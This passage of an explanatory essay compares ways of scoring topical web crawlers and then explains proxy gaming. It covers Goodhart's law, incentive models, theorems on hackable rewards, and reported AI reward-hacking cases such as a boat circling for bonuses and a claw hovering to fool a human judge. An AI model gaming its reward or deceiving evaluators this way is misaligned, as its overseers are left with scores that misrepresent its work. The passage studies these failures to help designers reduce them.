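Net value makes this choice explicit. B finds 50 fewer relevant pages than A but makes 9,000 fewer fetches, so A is better only if a relevant page is worth more than 180 times the cost of a fetch. If a fetch costs a hundredth of a cent, A is better when a relevant page is worth more than 1.8 cents.

C is also the right choice for some users. It beats B if v is less than about 6.7c, but if v is less than c it is best not to crawl at all. D is never the right choice, because it finds the same single page as C but makes 1,999 more fetches. It therefore does worse than C for any positive c, even without a special penalty for copies.

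The formula gives the two-hundredth page the same value as the first. Someone who wants the answer to one question may need only one good page, in which case C is the ideal crawler. Srinivasan, Menczer and Pant (2005) make a similar distinction in *A General Evaluation Framework for Topical Crawlers*. A person who wants a few relevant pages quickly needs a crawler that finds them early, while a crawler that builds a portal for a community needs high precision and recall after a long crawl.

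The formula also leaves out the user's time. If looking at a hit costs the user r, A's 4,000 hits cost 3,800r more to read than B's 200, and A is better only when

v > 180c + 76r

A person's time is usually worth far more than a download. If the time to read a hit is worth 100 fetches, a relevant page has to be worth 7,780 fetches before A is the better crawler.

So nobody can choose between A and B from the crawl records alone. The records contain the fetches, hits and relevant pages, but the user has to supply v and r. Each simpler score is a proxy that implicitly assumes values for them. Counting relevant pages, for example, amounts to setting c and r to zero.

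### Harvest rate in practice

*Focused crawling* (Chakrabarti, van den Berg and Dom, 1999) described a crawler that learned its subject from example pages instead of keywords. According to Pant and colleagues, the program first sorted the examples into the categories of a web directory such as Yahoo's. The user corrected any mistakes and marked the categories of interest. The program then trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a new page belonged to one of those categories. In "soft" mode, the crawler gave the links on a page a priority equal to that page's probability. In "hard" mode, it followed a page's links only if the page's most likely category fell under one that the user had marked.

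The researchers scored the crawler by its harvest rate, averaged over successive stretches of the crawl. Novak, reviewing work on focused crawlers, calls this the usual way to evaluate them. *Accelerated Focused Crawling through Online Relevance Feedback* (2002), by Chakrabarti, Punera and Subramanyam, gives a formula for the case where relevance is a probability:

harvest rate = (1/|V|) Σ Pr(c*|v)

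Here V is the set of pages fetched, |V| is their number, v is one page in the set (above, v was the value of a page), and Pr(c*|v) is the probability that the page is about the subject c*. The sum runs over all pages in V. A page with a probability of 0.5 counts as half a relevant page, so a crawler that fetches 100 such pages has the same harvest rate as one that fetches 50 pages that are certainly relevant and 50 that are certainly not.

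In the 2002 paper, the preferred measure is the loss rate, which is the share of fetches wasted, or one minus the harvest rate. The reasoning is that fetching relevant pages is worth the effort, so the main aim should be to waste less. This is reasonable for a crawler that runs until it is out of time or storage, because less waste then means more relevant pages. But C wastes no fetches, so its loss rate is zero.

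Experimenters can prevent C's trick by having every crawler fetch the same number of pages. If the limit is 1,000 pages and the scorer divides by 1,000 even if a crawler stops early, C gets 0.001. With a fixed denominator, harvest rate and the number of relevant pages always rank crawlers in the same order, and a crawler gains nothing by stopping early. Menczer, Pant and Srinivasan set such a limit in all their comparisons, and in most of them they also plot the scores as the crawl proceeds, so a reader can compare crawlers after any number of pages.

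*Evaluating Topic-Driven Web Crawlers* (Menczer, Pant and colleagues, 2001) points out another weakness in the 1999 evaluation. For some crawls, Chakrabarti and colleagues used the same classifier to steer the crawler and to judge the pages it found. If that classifier confused vacuum cleaners with vacuum tubes, it would lead a crawler looking for vacuum cleaners to pages about old radios and then count those pages as relevant, so the error would raise the harvest rate. This is close to asking the agent how well it did, even though the score comes from a formula.

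Srinivasan and colleagues liken scoring a crawler with the information it was given to testing a machine-learning program on its training data. In their experiments, the crawlers received only a few keywords. The scorer used longer descriptions that the crawlers were not given, written by volunteer editors of the Open Directory, a public catalogue of websites.

### Different measures, different winners

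Menczer and colleagues compared three crawlers on 100 subjects from Yahoo's directory, with a limit of 1,000 pages per subject. One was a best-first crawler. The second used PageRank, the method Google used to rank its results, and so favored pages that well-linked pages pointed to. The third, InfoSpiders, was a population of small agents that learned which links to follow.

The researchers pooled the pages from all three crawlers and used a separate search program, SMART, to rank them by how well they matched the subject. The best-first crawler's pages had the best average rank, followed by those of InfoSpiders. But of the 50 pages that SMART ranked highest, InfoSpiders had found 62%, the best-first crawler 52% and the PageRank crawler 12%.

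Both comparisons used the same pages and the same judge, and differed only in how they summarized the results. Each poor page a crawler fetches worsens its average rank but does not affect its share of the top 50. The best-first crawler resembled B in this respect, and InfoSpiders resembled A. The top 50 came from pages that at least one of the three crawlers had found, so that comparison does not count good pages that all three missed.

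InfoSpiders used something like net value internally. Each agent had a store of energy. When it fetched a page, it gained energy equal to the page's similarity to the subject, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lost a fixed amount. An agent with no energy died, and one whose energy reached 2 produced offspring. With ten starting pages, each fetch used 0.01, so the agents' initial energy was just enough for a full crawl of 1,000 pages that found nothing. Agents gained no energy from pages they had already visited, so they had no incentive to behave like D. The researchers nevertheless judged InfoSpiders by the same outside measures as its rivals, and it lost on most of them.

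The 2005 experiments covered 100 topics, with 4,000 pages per crawl, and started each crawl two links away from pages known to be relevant. They compared a breadth-first crawler, InfoSpiders and two best-first crawlers. One best-first crawler chose the single best link each time, while the other chose the best 256 links and followed them all before choosing again, so it also explored some less promising pages. The single-link crawler did well early on, but the 256-link crawler caught up with it and found more of the pages listed in the directory than any other crawler.

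The breadth-first crawler came last on every measure of what it found. But when Srinivasan and colleagues divided recall by computing time, it scored best early in the crawl, because it takes almost no time to decide which link to follow. InfoSpiders scored best later in the crawl. The best-first crawlers did worse on this measure because they had to keep sorting their lists of links.

The length of the crawl can also change which crawler scores best. In *Topical Web Crawlers*, Menczer, Pant and Srinivasan ran longer crawls of 50,000 pages, starting three links away from the known relevant pages. The exploratory best-first crawler was ahead at first and would have won if the crawls had stopped at 5,000 pages. InfoSpiders overtook it after about 7,500 pages and eventually found almost 70% of the known relevant pages.

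This last result is weaker than the others because the long crawls covered only ten subjects. The researchers count a difference as significant when error bars of one standard error do not overlap, which they equate with 68% confidence. The two leading crawlers did not differ significantly on the experiment's other measure, the average similarity of the pages to the subject.

In an endless crawl, Menczer and colleagues would also expect every crawler's average similarity to fall towards zero, because most of the pages it had fetched would be irrelevant, while recall would ideally rise towards 1. Either score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of pages fetched.

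These experiments are more than twenty years old, so their rankings may not apply to the crawlers companies run today. But the experiments do show that the disagreements in the invented example also occur with real programs.

### Estimating recall on the open web

In the invented example, recall is easy to calculate because we know there are exactly 400 relevant pages. On the open web, nobody has a full list of the relevant pages, so researchers have to estimate recall.

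Srinivasan and colleagues start from the pages that directory editors have listed under a subject, which they call targets. They treat the targets as a random sample of all the relevant pages and assume that a crawler finds the same share of both:

|R ∩ S| / |R| ≈ |T ∩ S| / |T|

R is the set of all relevant pages, S is the set of pages crawled, and T is the set of targets. Nobody can calculate the expression on the left, which is the true recall, but calculating the one on the right requires only the directory and the crawl records.

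Suppose editors have listed 40 of the 400 pages about repairing vacuum cleaners. B finds 150 of the 400, so it should find about 15 of the 40, for an estimated recall of 0.375. With only 40 targets, the estimate will typically be off by about seven percentage points by chance. An error that size can make it hard to tell A's 0.5 from B's 0.375 on a single subject, which is one reason to average over many subjects.

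The same method badly underestimates harvest rate if the scorer counts only targets as relevant. B would appear to have found 15 relevant pages in 1,000 fetches instead of 150. If the targets are a random sample, every crawler's score falls by about the same proportion, so their ranking should stay the same. The researchers also compared each crawled page with the editors' descriptions, so that a crawler could get credit for good pages the editors had not listed.

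Editors are probably more likely to list well-known pages, which many links lead to. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the breadth-first crawler did better on subjects whose targets were well linked, though the correlation was a modest 0.27. They found no significant effect for the other three crawlers. If obscure relevant pages are harder to reach, recall measured on targets will be too high, and by different amounts for different crawlers.

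Whoever defines the subject also affects recall. When the researchers broadened their subjects to include more specific subtopics, the crawlers found more targets but a smaller share of the total, because the number of targets grew faster than the number found. A crawler's owner could raise its recall by defining the subject so narrowly that there are few relevant pages to miss.

Another way to measure recall is to work with a collection small enough to know completely. In *Efficient Crawling Through URL Ordering*, Cho, Garcia-Molina and Page (1998) downloaded much of Stanford University's website and treated the 179,000 pages they could reach as the whole web. They were looking for important pages, not pages on a subject. By one of their definitions, a page was important if at least 100 links led to it, and about 1,400 pages qualified. One crawler had found half of these after visiting a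 fifth of the collection, which gives a recall of 0.5 and a harvest rate of about 0.02, the same figures as A's.

The researchers could also calculate how well a perfect crawler would do. If it is allowed K fetches and there are H important pages, with K smaller than H, its recall cannot exceed K/H. C's recall of 0.0025 is low, but no crawler could do better with a single fetch. Results from a closed collection may not hold elsewhere, since one university's pages may link to each other differently from pages on the rest of the web.

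### Copies, traps and other people's servers

D is realistic, because a crawler can easily fetch the same page many times under different addresses. A web address can include or omit the name of a default file, and a special character can appear in plain or encoded form. Pant and colleagues recommend converting every address to a standard form before adding it to the frontier. This prevents many repeats, but it cannot detect a copy at a completely different address.

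A scorer who overlooks copies will give D a perfect precision and harvest rate. If copies also count towards recall, D will have found 2,000 of 400 pages, an absurd recall of 5. Deleting copies from the list of hits before calculating precision does not help, because D would have one relevant hit out of one and still score 1. Its harvest rate would still be 0.0005 if the scorer counts every fetch.

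A crawler trap is a site that generates endless new addresses, by accident or on purpose. When Cho and his co-authors stopped their download, they knew of 784,592 addresses at Stanford. One server, which had a program that could generate an unlimited number of pages, accounted for 352,944 of them, or 45%.

How much damage a trap does depends on its contents and on the measure. A trap full of irrelevant pages lowers the harvest rate. It doesn't affect precision if the crawler leaves those pages out of its hits, and it reduces recall only by using up fetches. A trap full of relevant-looking pages can raise the number of hits without limit. If the scorer also counts those pages among the relevant pages that exist, recall falls towards zero for every crawler that stays out of the trap. Ordinary websites cause a milder version of the problem. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, advertisements,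 navigation panels and automatically generated pages contain many irrelevant links, which reduce the harvest rate.

None of the measures in the table accounts for the burden on the people whose servers the crawler visits. Every fetch uses some of a server's capacity, and some also have side effects. Cho and colleagues avoided addresses that were likely to run programs, partly because a crawler might cast an unintended vote in an online election. They also tested their crawlers on a stored copy of the site so repeated experiments would not overload the real servers.

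Many site owners publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers should not fetch. A crawler that ignores the file may find relevant pages that crawlers obeying it skip, and so have higher recall. A measure of relevant pages found would reward the crawler for ignoring the file.

Harvest rate can penalise good behaviour too. Pant and colleagues suggest that a crawler should fetch no more than one page from the same site in any 100 consecutive fetches. This reduces the load on the site, limits the harm from traps and makes the collection more varied. Suppose a single site has 50 relevant pages. A crawler that ignored the limit could collect them in 50 fetches, with a harvest rate of 1. A crawler that followed it would need about 4,900 fetches, and if it found nothing relevant elsewhere, its harvest rate would be about 0.01.

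A designer who cares about this can include it in net value. If each fetch costs the server's owner s, then A is better than B only when v is greater than 180(c + s), ignoring the user's reading time. Alternatively, the designer can score only crawlers that respect robots.txt and stay within a limit on the rate of fetching.

### Counting the pages in an index

In 2003, Menczer and colleagues noted that Google, then the largest search engine, reported searching 2 billion pages. They compared this with an estimate that the web had between 4 and 10 billion static pages, which would put Google's coverage between 20% and 50%. Google supplied the page count itself, and the uncertainty about the web's size alone makes the highest coverage figure two and a half times the lowest.

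The size of an index mattered because a search engine cannot return a page it has not indexed. But a page count is more like A's 4,000 hits than its 200 relevant ones, because it includes any copies, pages from traps, and pages nobody would want to read.

The size of an index also does not show how many entries are out of date. Menczer and colleagues cite a study by Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000) that checked 720,000 pages every day for about four months. Half of the pages changed within about 50 days, and half of those at .com addresses changed within 11. Keeping an index accurate therefore takes regular repeat visits, which do not make it larger. A company that wanted to report the biggest index would do better to use each fetch on a new page and let the old entries go out of date. The rule that gave InfoSpiders no energy for a second visit has the same drawback, because it discourages a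 crawler from checking whether a page has changed as well as from collecting copies.

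## Why does an agent that maximises a measure miss what its designer wanted?

The crawler that fetched 2,000 copies of one page had the most relevant hits but found its user only one useful page. The textbook's example of this problem is a vacuum cleaner scored by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift.

### A cleaner that makes its own dirt

In the 1995 version of *Intelligent Agents*, a clever agent brings in a load of dirt each morning, quickly cleans it up and gets a good score. In the third edition, the agent instead dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again. The 1995 version explains that a designer who wants a clean floor may score the agent on the dirt it collects because weighing dirt is easier than judging how clean the floor is.

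Neither trick works in the textbook's two-square world, where the cleaner can only move left, move right or suck. Suppose it can also dump one unit of dirt from its bag onto its current square. Each dirty square holds one unit, both squares start dirty, and the cleaner starts on A and runs for 1,000 steps.

| Cleaner | Units of dirt removed | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: cleans both squares and dumps nothing | 2 | 1,998 |
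| Dumper: stays on A, sucking and dumping in turn | 500 | 500 |
| Tidier dumper: cleans both squares, then dumps and sucks in turn on B | 500 | 1,499 |

The first dumper leaves A clean after every other step and never touches B. It removes 250 times as much dirt as the honest cleaner but earns only about a quarter as many points for clean squares, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the measure. No cleaner can remove more than 500 units in 1,000 steps, because it has to spend a step dumping almost every unit before it can suck it up. The tidier dumper also removes 500 units, so a designer who measures only dirt removed scores the two dumpers equally, even though the tidier one leaves the floor cleaner.

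Between editions, the warning changed from "you often get what you ask for" to saying that you do get what you ask for if the agent is rational. The later version follows from the definition of a rational agent, which picks whatever it expects to score highest, so it will dump dirt if it knows that doing so raises its score. "Often" describes real agents better, because they may never discover that dumping dirt helps their score.

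The designer could subtract the dirt that the cleaner dumps. The first dumper would then score 0 and the honest cleaner 2. But a cleaner that knocked over a plant pot, or left the door open on a windy day, would still earn points for cleaning up the mess it caused, unless somebody traced all the dirt to its source. If the designer scores the state of the floor instead, the source of the dirt doesn't matter.

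### Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

The warning is older than the textbook, and three writers of the 1970s usually get the credit for it, although they made different claims.

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, Kerr (1995) argues that people work out what earns rewards and then do it, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. For example, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, but those who received too much usually kept quiet, so new employees soon learned to pay when in doubt. The pay scheme, meant to reward performance, made this worse by encouraging attendance instead. Outstanding workers got a 5% rise, ordinary ones 4%, and grossly negligent ones 3%, but anyone absent or late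 three times in six months lost the whole rise.

Some of Kerr's examples show less than he implies. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who examined people for the courts earned $325 if they found a person incapacitated and $125 if they did not, and 570 of the 598 cases completed in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. Paying more for one finding was a bad idea, but the rate might have been high anyway, because families may mostly go to court when the incapacity is obvious. Kerr gives no figures from a county that paid a flat fee.

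Kerr lists four causes of such schemes, and the first is managers' fascination with an "objective" criterion. He means a simple number, whereas Russell and Norvig mean a standard set by someone other than the agent. The insurance company's count was objective in both senses. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that an organisation often has to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward scheme that looks foolish may be a sensible way to do so. Such a compromise may look like a mistake to an observer who judges it by only one of the goals.

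In the early 1970s, central banks tried to steer their economies by setting targets for the money supply, because some measures of it had predicted the economy well. Those predictions then failed. In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the British economist Goodhart recalls that an oil shock and a property boom and bust would have explained some decline, but that the relationships broke down most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he therefore proposed a law that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

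Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway joke, but he was still applying it three decades later, to the European Central Bank (Goodhart, 2006). *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites some evidence for it from a comparison of developed economies by Andersen (1985). In each country, the measure of money that policymakers targeted was related to the economy differently from the measures they left alone. The familiar version of the law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase and a stronger claim than Goodhart's "will tend to".

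Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, argued that the more heavily officials rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. For example, a school that drills its pupils for a test ends up with a misleading score and worse teaching.

None of the three gives a full account of how the score and the goal diverge. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites Manheim and Garrabrant's (2018) list of four mechanisms. A designer choosing a measure benefits most from separating luck, neglect and manipulation, because they have different remedies.

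### Lucky winners

A designer can be disappointed even if no agent responds to the measure at all. Suppose she tests many cleaners once and buys the one with the highest score. Each score s is the cleaner's true quality plus a random error. If both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other, the best estimate of the winner's quality, measured from the average, is

expected quality = s · (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

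When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A cleaner that scores 4 points above average is probably only 2 points better than average, because high scorers tend to be good and lucky in equal parts.

Choosing by score still helps. If the designer tests 100 cleaners, and quality and test error both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner will typically score about 3.5 above average and be about 1.8 better than average. With a perfect test, she could have expected the winner to be about 2.5 better than average. She will have chosen a good cleaner but will overestimate how good it is. She can reduce the error by testing each cleaner more than once. If she averages four tests, she can expect a cleaner that scores 4 above average to be 3.2 better than average.

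These figures depend on how the errors are distributed. Suppose one scale in 1,000 is stuck and reads 50 whatever the cleaner does, while no working scale reads above 10. With 100 cleaners, each on its own scale, a stuck scale has about a one-in-ten chance of deciding the winner. Searching 10,000 cleaners gives a worse result than searching 100, because a stuck scale almost certainly decides the winner, which is then on average no better than a cleaner chosen at random.

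Luck may also explain part of what Goodhart noticed. If central banks chose the measures of money with the best predictive record, some of that record was probably chance, and those measures would have done worse afterwards even if nobody had tried to control them.

### What the measure leaves out

In the earlier model of a firm and its employee, the measure led the employee to work hard on the wrong days. A measure can also draw effort away from a whole part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with schoolteachers paid by their pupils' test results. These teachers may concentrate on the basic skills that the test covers and neglect untested qualities such as curiosity and clear thinking.

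She receives a salary plus a bonus of α for each point on the test. She enjoys teaching up to a point, so she would do some of both kinds without a bonus. With one, she increases her effort on basic skills until a little more would cost her as much as it pays. If the two kinds of teaching draw on the same energy, this extra work makes the other kind more tiring, and she does less of it. The school has to weigh what it gains on basic skills against what it loses elsewhere. The best bonus is

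α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school gains from a little more teaching of basic skills and of thinking skills, respectively. The C terms describe how the teacher's costs change with effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much thinking-skills teaching she drops for each extra unit of basic-skills teaching. In the denominator, r is how much she dislikes risk and σ² is how noisy the test is.

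If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the denominator is 1. Suppose B₁ is 10 and she drops half a unit of thinking skills for each extra unit of basic skills. If B₂ is 8, the best bonus is 6. If B₂ is 20, the best bonus is zero, even though the school values basic skills and the test may measure them perfectly. If B₂ is 24, the formula gives −2, a penalty for good results. A teacher who can lower the results without effort would then do so, and the school would be better off paying no bonus. But if teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than B₁ alone would justify.

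Holmstrom and Milgrom then take a more extreme case, a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and a job done without care is worth nothing to her. An hour of work takes him the same effort whether he spends it on finishing on time or on taking care. He is happy to work up to some number of hours without extra pay.

Suppose that number is 40 and the job is worth the square root of the product of care hours and speed hours. On a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the homeowner's wishes and spends 20 hours on each, which makes the job worth 20. If she offers a bonus for speed, however small, every hour he spends on care costs him part of the bonus, so he spends none and the job is worth 0. If she penalises speed instead, he stops hurrying altogether and works fewer hours. Holmstrom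 and Milgrom prove that the fixed wage is best even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

The sudden collapse depends on the assumption that the hours are perfectly interchangeable. A builder who takes pride in his work would cut back on the unmeasured part more gradually. The prediction that firms will avoid strong incentives where important work goes unmeasured fits some evidence. Fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. A manager paid by the month's sales who neglected the building would be damaging the company's property, while a franchisee would be damaging his own. Other differences between owners and employees could also explain why they were paid differently.

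Making only the test more accurate does not help here. With less noise in the test, the formula gives a stronger bonus whenever the numerator is positive. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the job instead, with one teacher responsible for basic skills and another for thinking skills. The first teacher can then earn a bonus without having any unmeasured work to neglect.

The builder's fixed wage is harder to copy in software, because a program that maximises a score has no goodwill to guide its work once the score is removed. The nearest equivalent may be to train the program to copy examples of good work, which Skalse and colleagues mention as a possible alternative to maximising a reward.

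### Work that only raises the score

An agent may also put effort into distorting the measure itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention manipulated accounting figures and a geography teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to a state test. They note that an employer facing manipulation should weaken the incentive, as with a noisy measure.

A small model shows how much. An agent does a units of real work, at a cost of a²/2, and m units of manipulation, at a cost of km²/2. The score is a + m and the employer pays β for each point, but only real work is worth anything to her, at 1 per unit. The agent chooses a = β and m = β/k. After both costs, the net value is

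β − β²/2 − β²/(2k)

which is greatest when β = k/(k + 1).

| Cost of manipulation (k) | Best pay per point | Real work | Manipulation | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation impossible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When k is 1, half of the score is fake even under the best possible scheme. If the employer ignores manipulation and pays the full value of 1 per point, the score rises from 1 to 2, which would look like a success to somebody watching only the score, but the net value falls from 0.25 to 0.

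The dumper's score is accurate, since it really did pick up 500 units of dirt. Leaning on the scale, or taping a picture over a camera as in the delusion-box example, would be a different kind of manipulation. Some researchers call this second kind "tampering" and reserve "gaming" for tricks like dumping. Skalse and colleagues think the distinction is somewhat imprecise, because a measure could in principle penalise tampering if the states it scores include the scale and the camera. Averaging more readings doesn't help in either case, because the agent affects them all. The employer has to make manipulation harder or tie less pay to the score.

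### When is a proxy impossible to game?

Skalse and colleagues ask when a designer could be sure that a proxy is safe. They call a proxy and the true measure *hackable* if the two measures rank some pair of policies (agent functions that may include random choices) in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and an agent that improves its proxy score can never do worse by the true measure.

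Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because cleaning one more of the rewarded rooms adds at least as much true value as the robot could lose by skipping the kitchen. If she rewards only the attic, the robot will rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the attic is worth 1 to her and the other two together are worth 2. Roughly, the owner can leave out details as long as together they matter no more than any single thing she includes.

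Treating unequal things as equal is also risky. Suppose the robot gets 1 point per room. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is still unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot will wrongly rank the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

Even the safe version fails once the robot can make random choices. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 0. A robot that cleans the attic with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise does nothing averages 0.1 on both measures. The proxy therefore ranks the second robot higher, even though its true value is lower.

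Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If an agent can use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true measure does and those that give every policy the same score. The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one policy:

1. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable and does not give every policy the same score. Then one policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both.
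2. The agent can mix these two, following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both scores rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest.
3. Any other policy therefore ties with one mixture by the true measure and with one by the proxy.
4. If these were different mixtures, one halfway between them would beat the policy by one measure and lose to it by the other, which would make the proxy hackable.
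5. So they are the same mixture for every policy, and the two measures rank all policies identically.

The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions where the reward depends only on the current step. It still holds if the designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, so she cannot avoid the problem by assuming a competent agent.

That result does not hold when the agent has a finite list of policies, such as all those without random choices. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true measure. But a designer would need to know a good deal about the true measure to find one.

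Limiting an agent's actions does not by itself ensure that a measure matches what the designer wanted. Suppose we score the textbook's cleaner, which cannot dump dirt, by the amount of dirt it removes. One cleaner sucks up the dirt on A and stops, removing 1 unit of dirt and earning 1,000 points for clean squares. Another waits until the last three steps and then cleans both squares. It ranks higher because it removes 2 units, although it earns only 4 points for clean squares.

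Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it puts any pair of policies in the wrong order, even a pair the agent would never meet. A robot learning to wash dishes might technically have a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, which would make the proxy hackable but wouldn't be a reason to worry. An unhackable proxy rules out gaming, but gaming is only a possibility when the proxy is hackable.

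*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, relaxes the definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The harmless climate-change case then no longer counts as hacking. However, whether a policy counts now depends on the choice of base policy. The dumper earns 500 points, far fewer than an honest cleaner's 1,998 but more than a machine that never leaves its cupboard.

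A designer can sometimes meet this weaker standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a policy optimal for its repaired proxy does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. The proxy is therefore not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, but the policy could still be far from the best available.

### How much can an omission cost?

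A hackable proxy might do its designer very little harm, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identify conditions under which the harm has no limit. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another.

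Suppose a household cares about the cleanliness of its floor, c, and the condition of its carpet, k. Harder scrubbing wears out the carpet, so c + k cannot exceed 4. The household's utility is

U = 2 − e^(−c) − e^(−k)

so each further improvement in either attribute is worth less than the last. The robot maximises c alone.

| Cleanliness (the proxy) | Carpet | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
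| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.39 |
| 8 | −4 | −52.60 |

At first the robot does what the household wants, because the floor is dirty and the carpet is in good condition. Past the midpoint, the damage to the carpet outweighs each gain in cleanliness, and a household that had learned to trust the robot would be unprepared for the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. The website's designers include advertising revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, but leave out content diversity and the community's well-being.

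Their main theorem has two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This is true here because extra cleanliness becomes nearly worthless while wear to the carpet becomes more and more harmful. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. If both conditions hold, a robot that keeps optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, regardless of which attributes the designer left out or which optimisation method the robot uses.

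The outcome depends largely on the second condition. If the carpet's condition cannot fall below 0, the robot ends with a utility of 0.98, the same value it started with. If it cannot fall below 1, the robot ends at 1.58, and the household gains from using a crude proxy.

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still do great harm if it contains an error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, or a terminal goal, which is worth M. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. The proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a reward of M/20.

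If the wait is about 1,000 steps, an agent that pursues the terminal goal averages roughly M/1,000 per step. One that stays at the instrumental goal collects M/20 on every step, about 50 times as much, so an agent that maximises its reward stays there. A cleaner that received a little reward for having a charged battery might sit on its charger for the same reason.

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet rigorously shown that even slight errors in a reward could be catastrophic. The 2025 theorem proves something close to this claim for one constructed environment. It does not show how often real tasks share that environment's structure, in which a small reward is always available and a large one takes a long time to earn.

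### Where proxies work

The robot's proxy failed because maximising cleanliness wore out the carpet. A designer can prevent this by restricting the robot to actions that leave the carpet as it is, so that every gain in cleanliness is a gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the same holds for any set of omitted attributes, provided the robot keeps them constant. But a designer who left an attribute out of the measure will probably also forget to protect it.

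She can also change the proxy during the work. At the start, a small improvement in cleanliness is worth about 55 times as much to the household as an equal improvement in the carpet. At the midpoint the two are worth the same, and that is when to stop or give the robot a new objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility will keep rising if the person repeatedly chooses the attributes that matter most at that moment, the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks, and it lowers an omitted attribute only when that helps the proxy. Without the last condition, a robot could ruin the carpet for an imperceptible gain in cleanliness, and the only safe choice would be never to switch it on. The robot must also not prevent her from changing its objective.

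Another option is to limit how hard the agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several studies that propose this, including Taylor's 2016 work on quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a base policy that people consider reasonably safe and ranks the actions that policy might take by their proxy score. It then picks at random from, say, the top tenth, in proportion to how often the base policy would choose each action. An action that the base policy takes once in 10,000 times will come up at most once in 1,000. A full maximiser would take it every time if it had the highest score.

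The expected harm is therefore at most ten times what the base policy would cause. This limit is useful if the base policy is nearly harmless, but even occasional serious damage from that policy would make the limit too high to offer much protection. Picking from the top hundredth instead would usually raise the proxy score, but also raise the limit to a hundred times the base policy's expected harm.

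## How often do AI agents game their measures, and what reduces it?

Proving that a measure can be gamed does not establish how often agents will game it, and until 2025 the evidence on frequency was mostly anecdotal. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, retell a case from 1998, in which a program that evolved ways of landing a simulated aircraft got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, repeats three cases from a collection that DeepMind researchers published in 2020. A boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race, a robot claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human judge thought it had grasped it, and a simulated body slid along the ground through a fault in the simulator instead of learning to walk. Programs that don't learn from rewards can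 do something similar. In 2018 Zech and colleagues found that a program trained to spot pneumonia on chest scans was recognising hospitals where pneumonia was common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. These cases show that gaming happens but not how often, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

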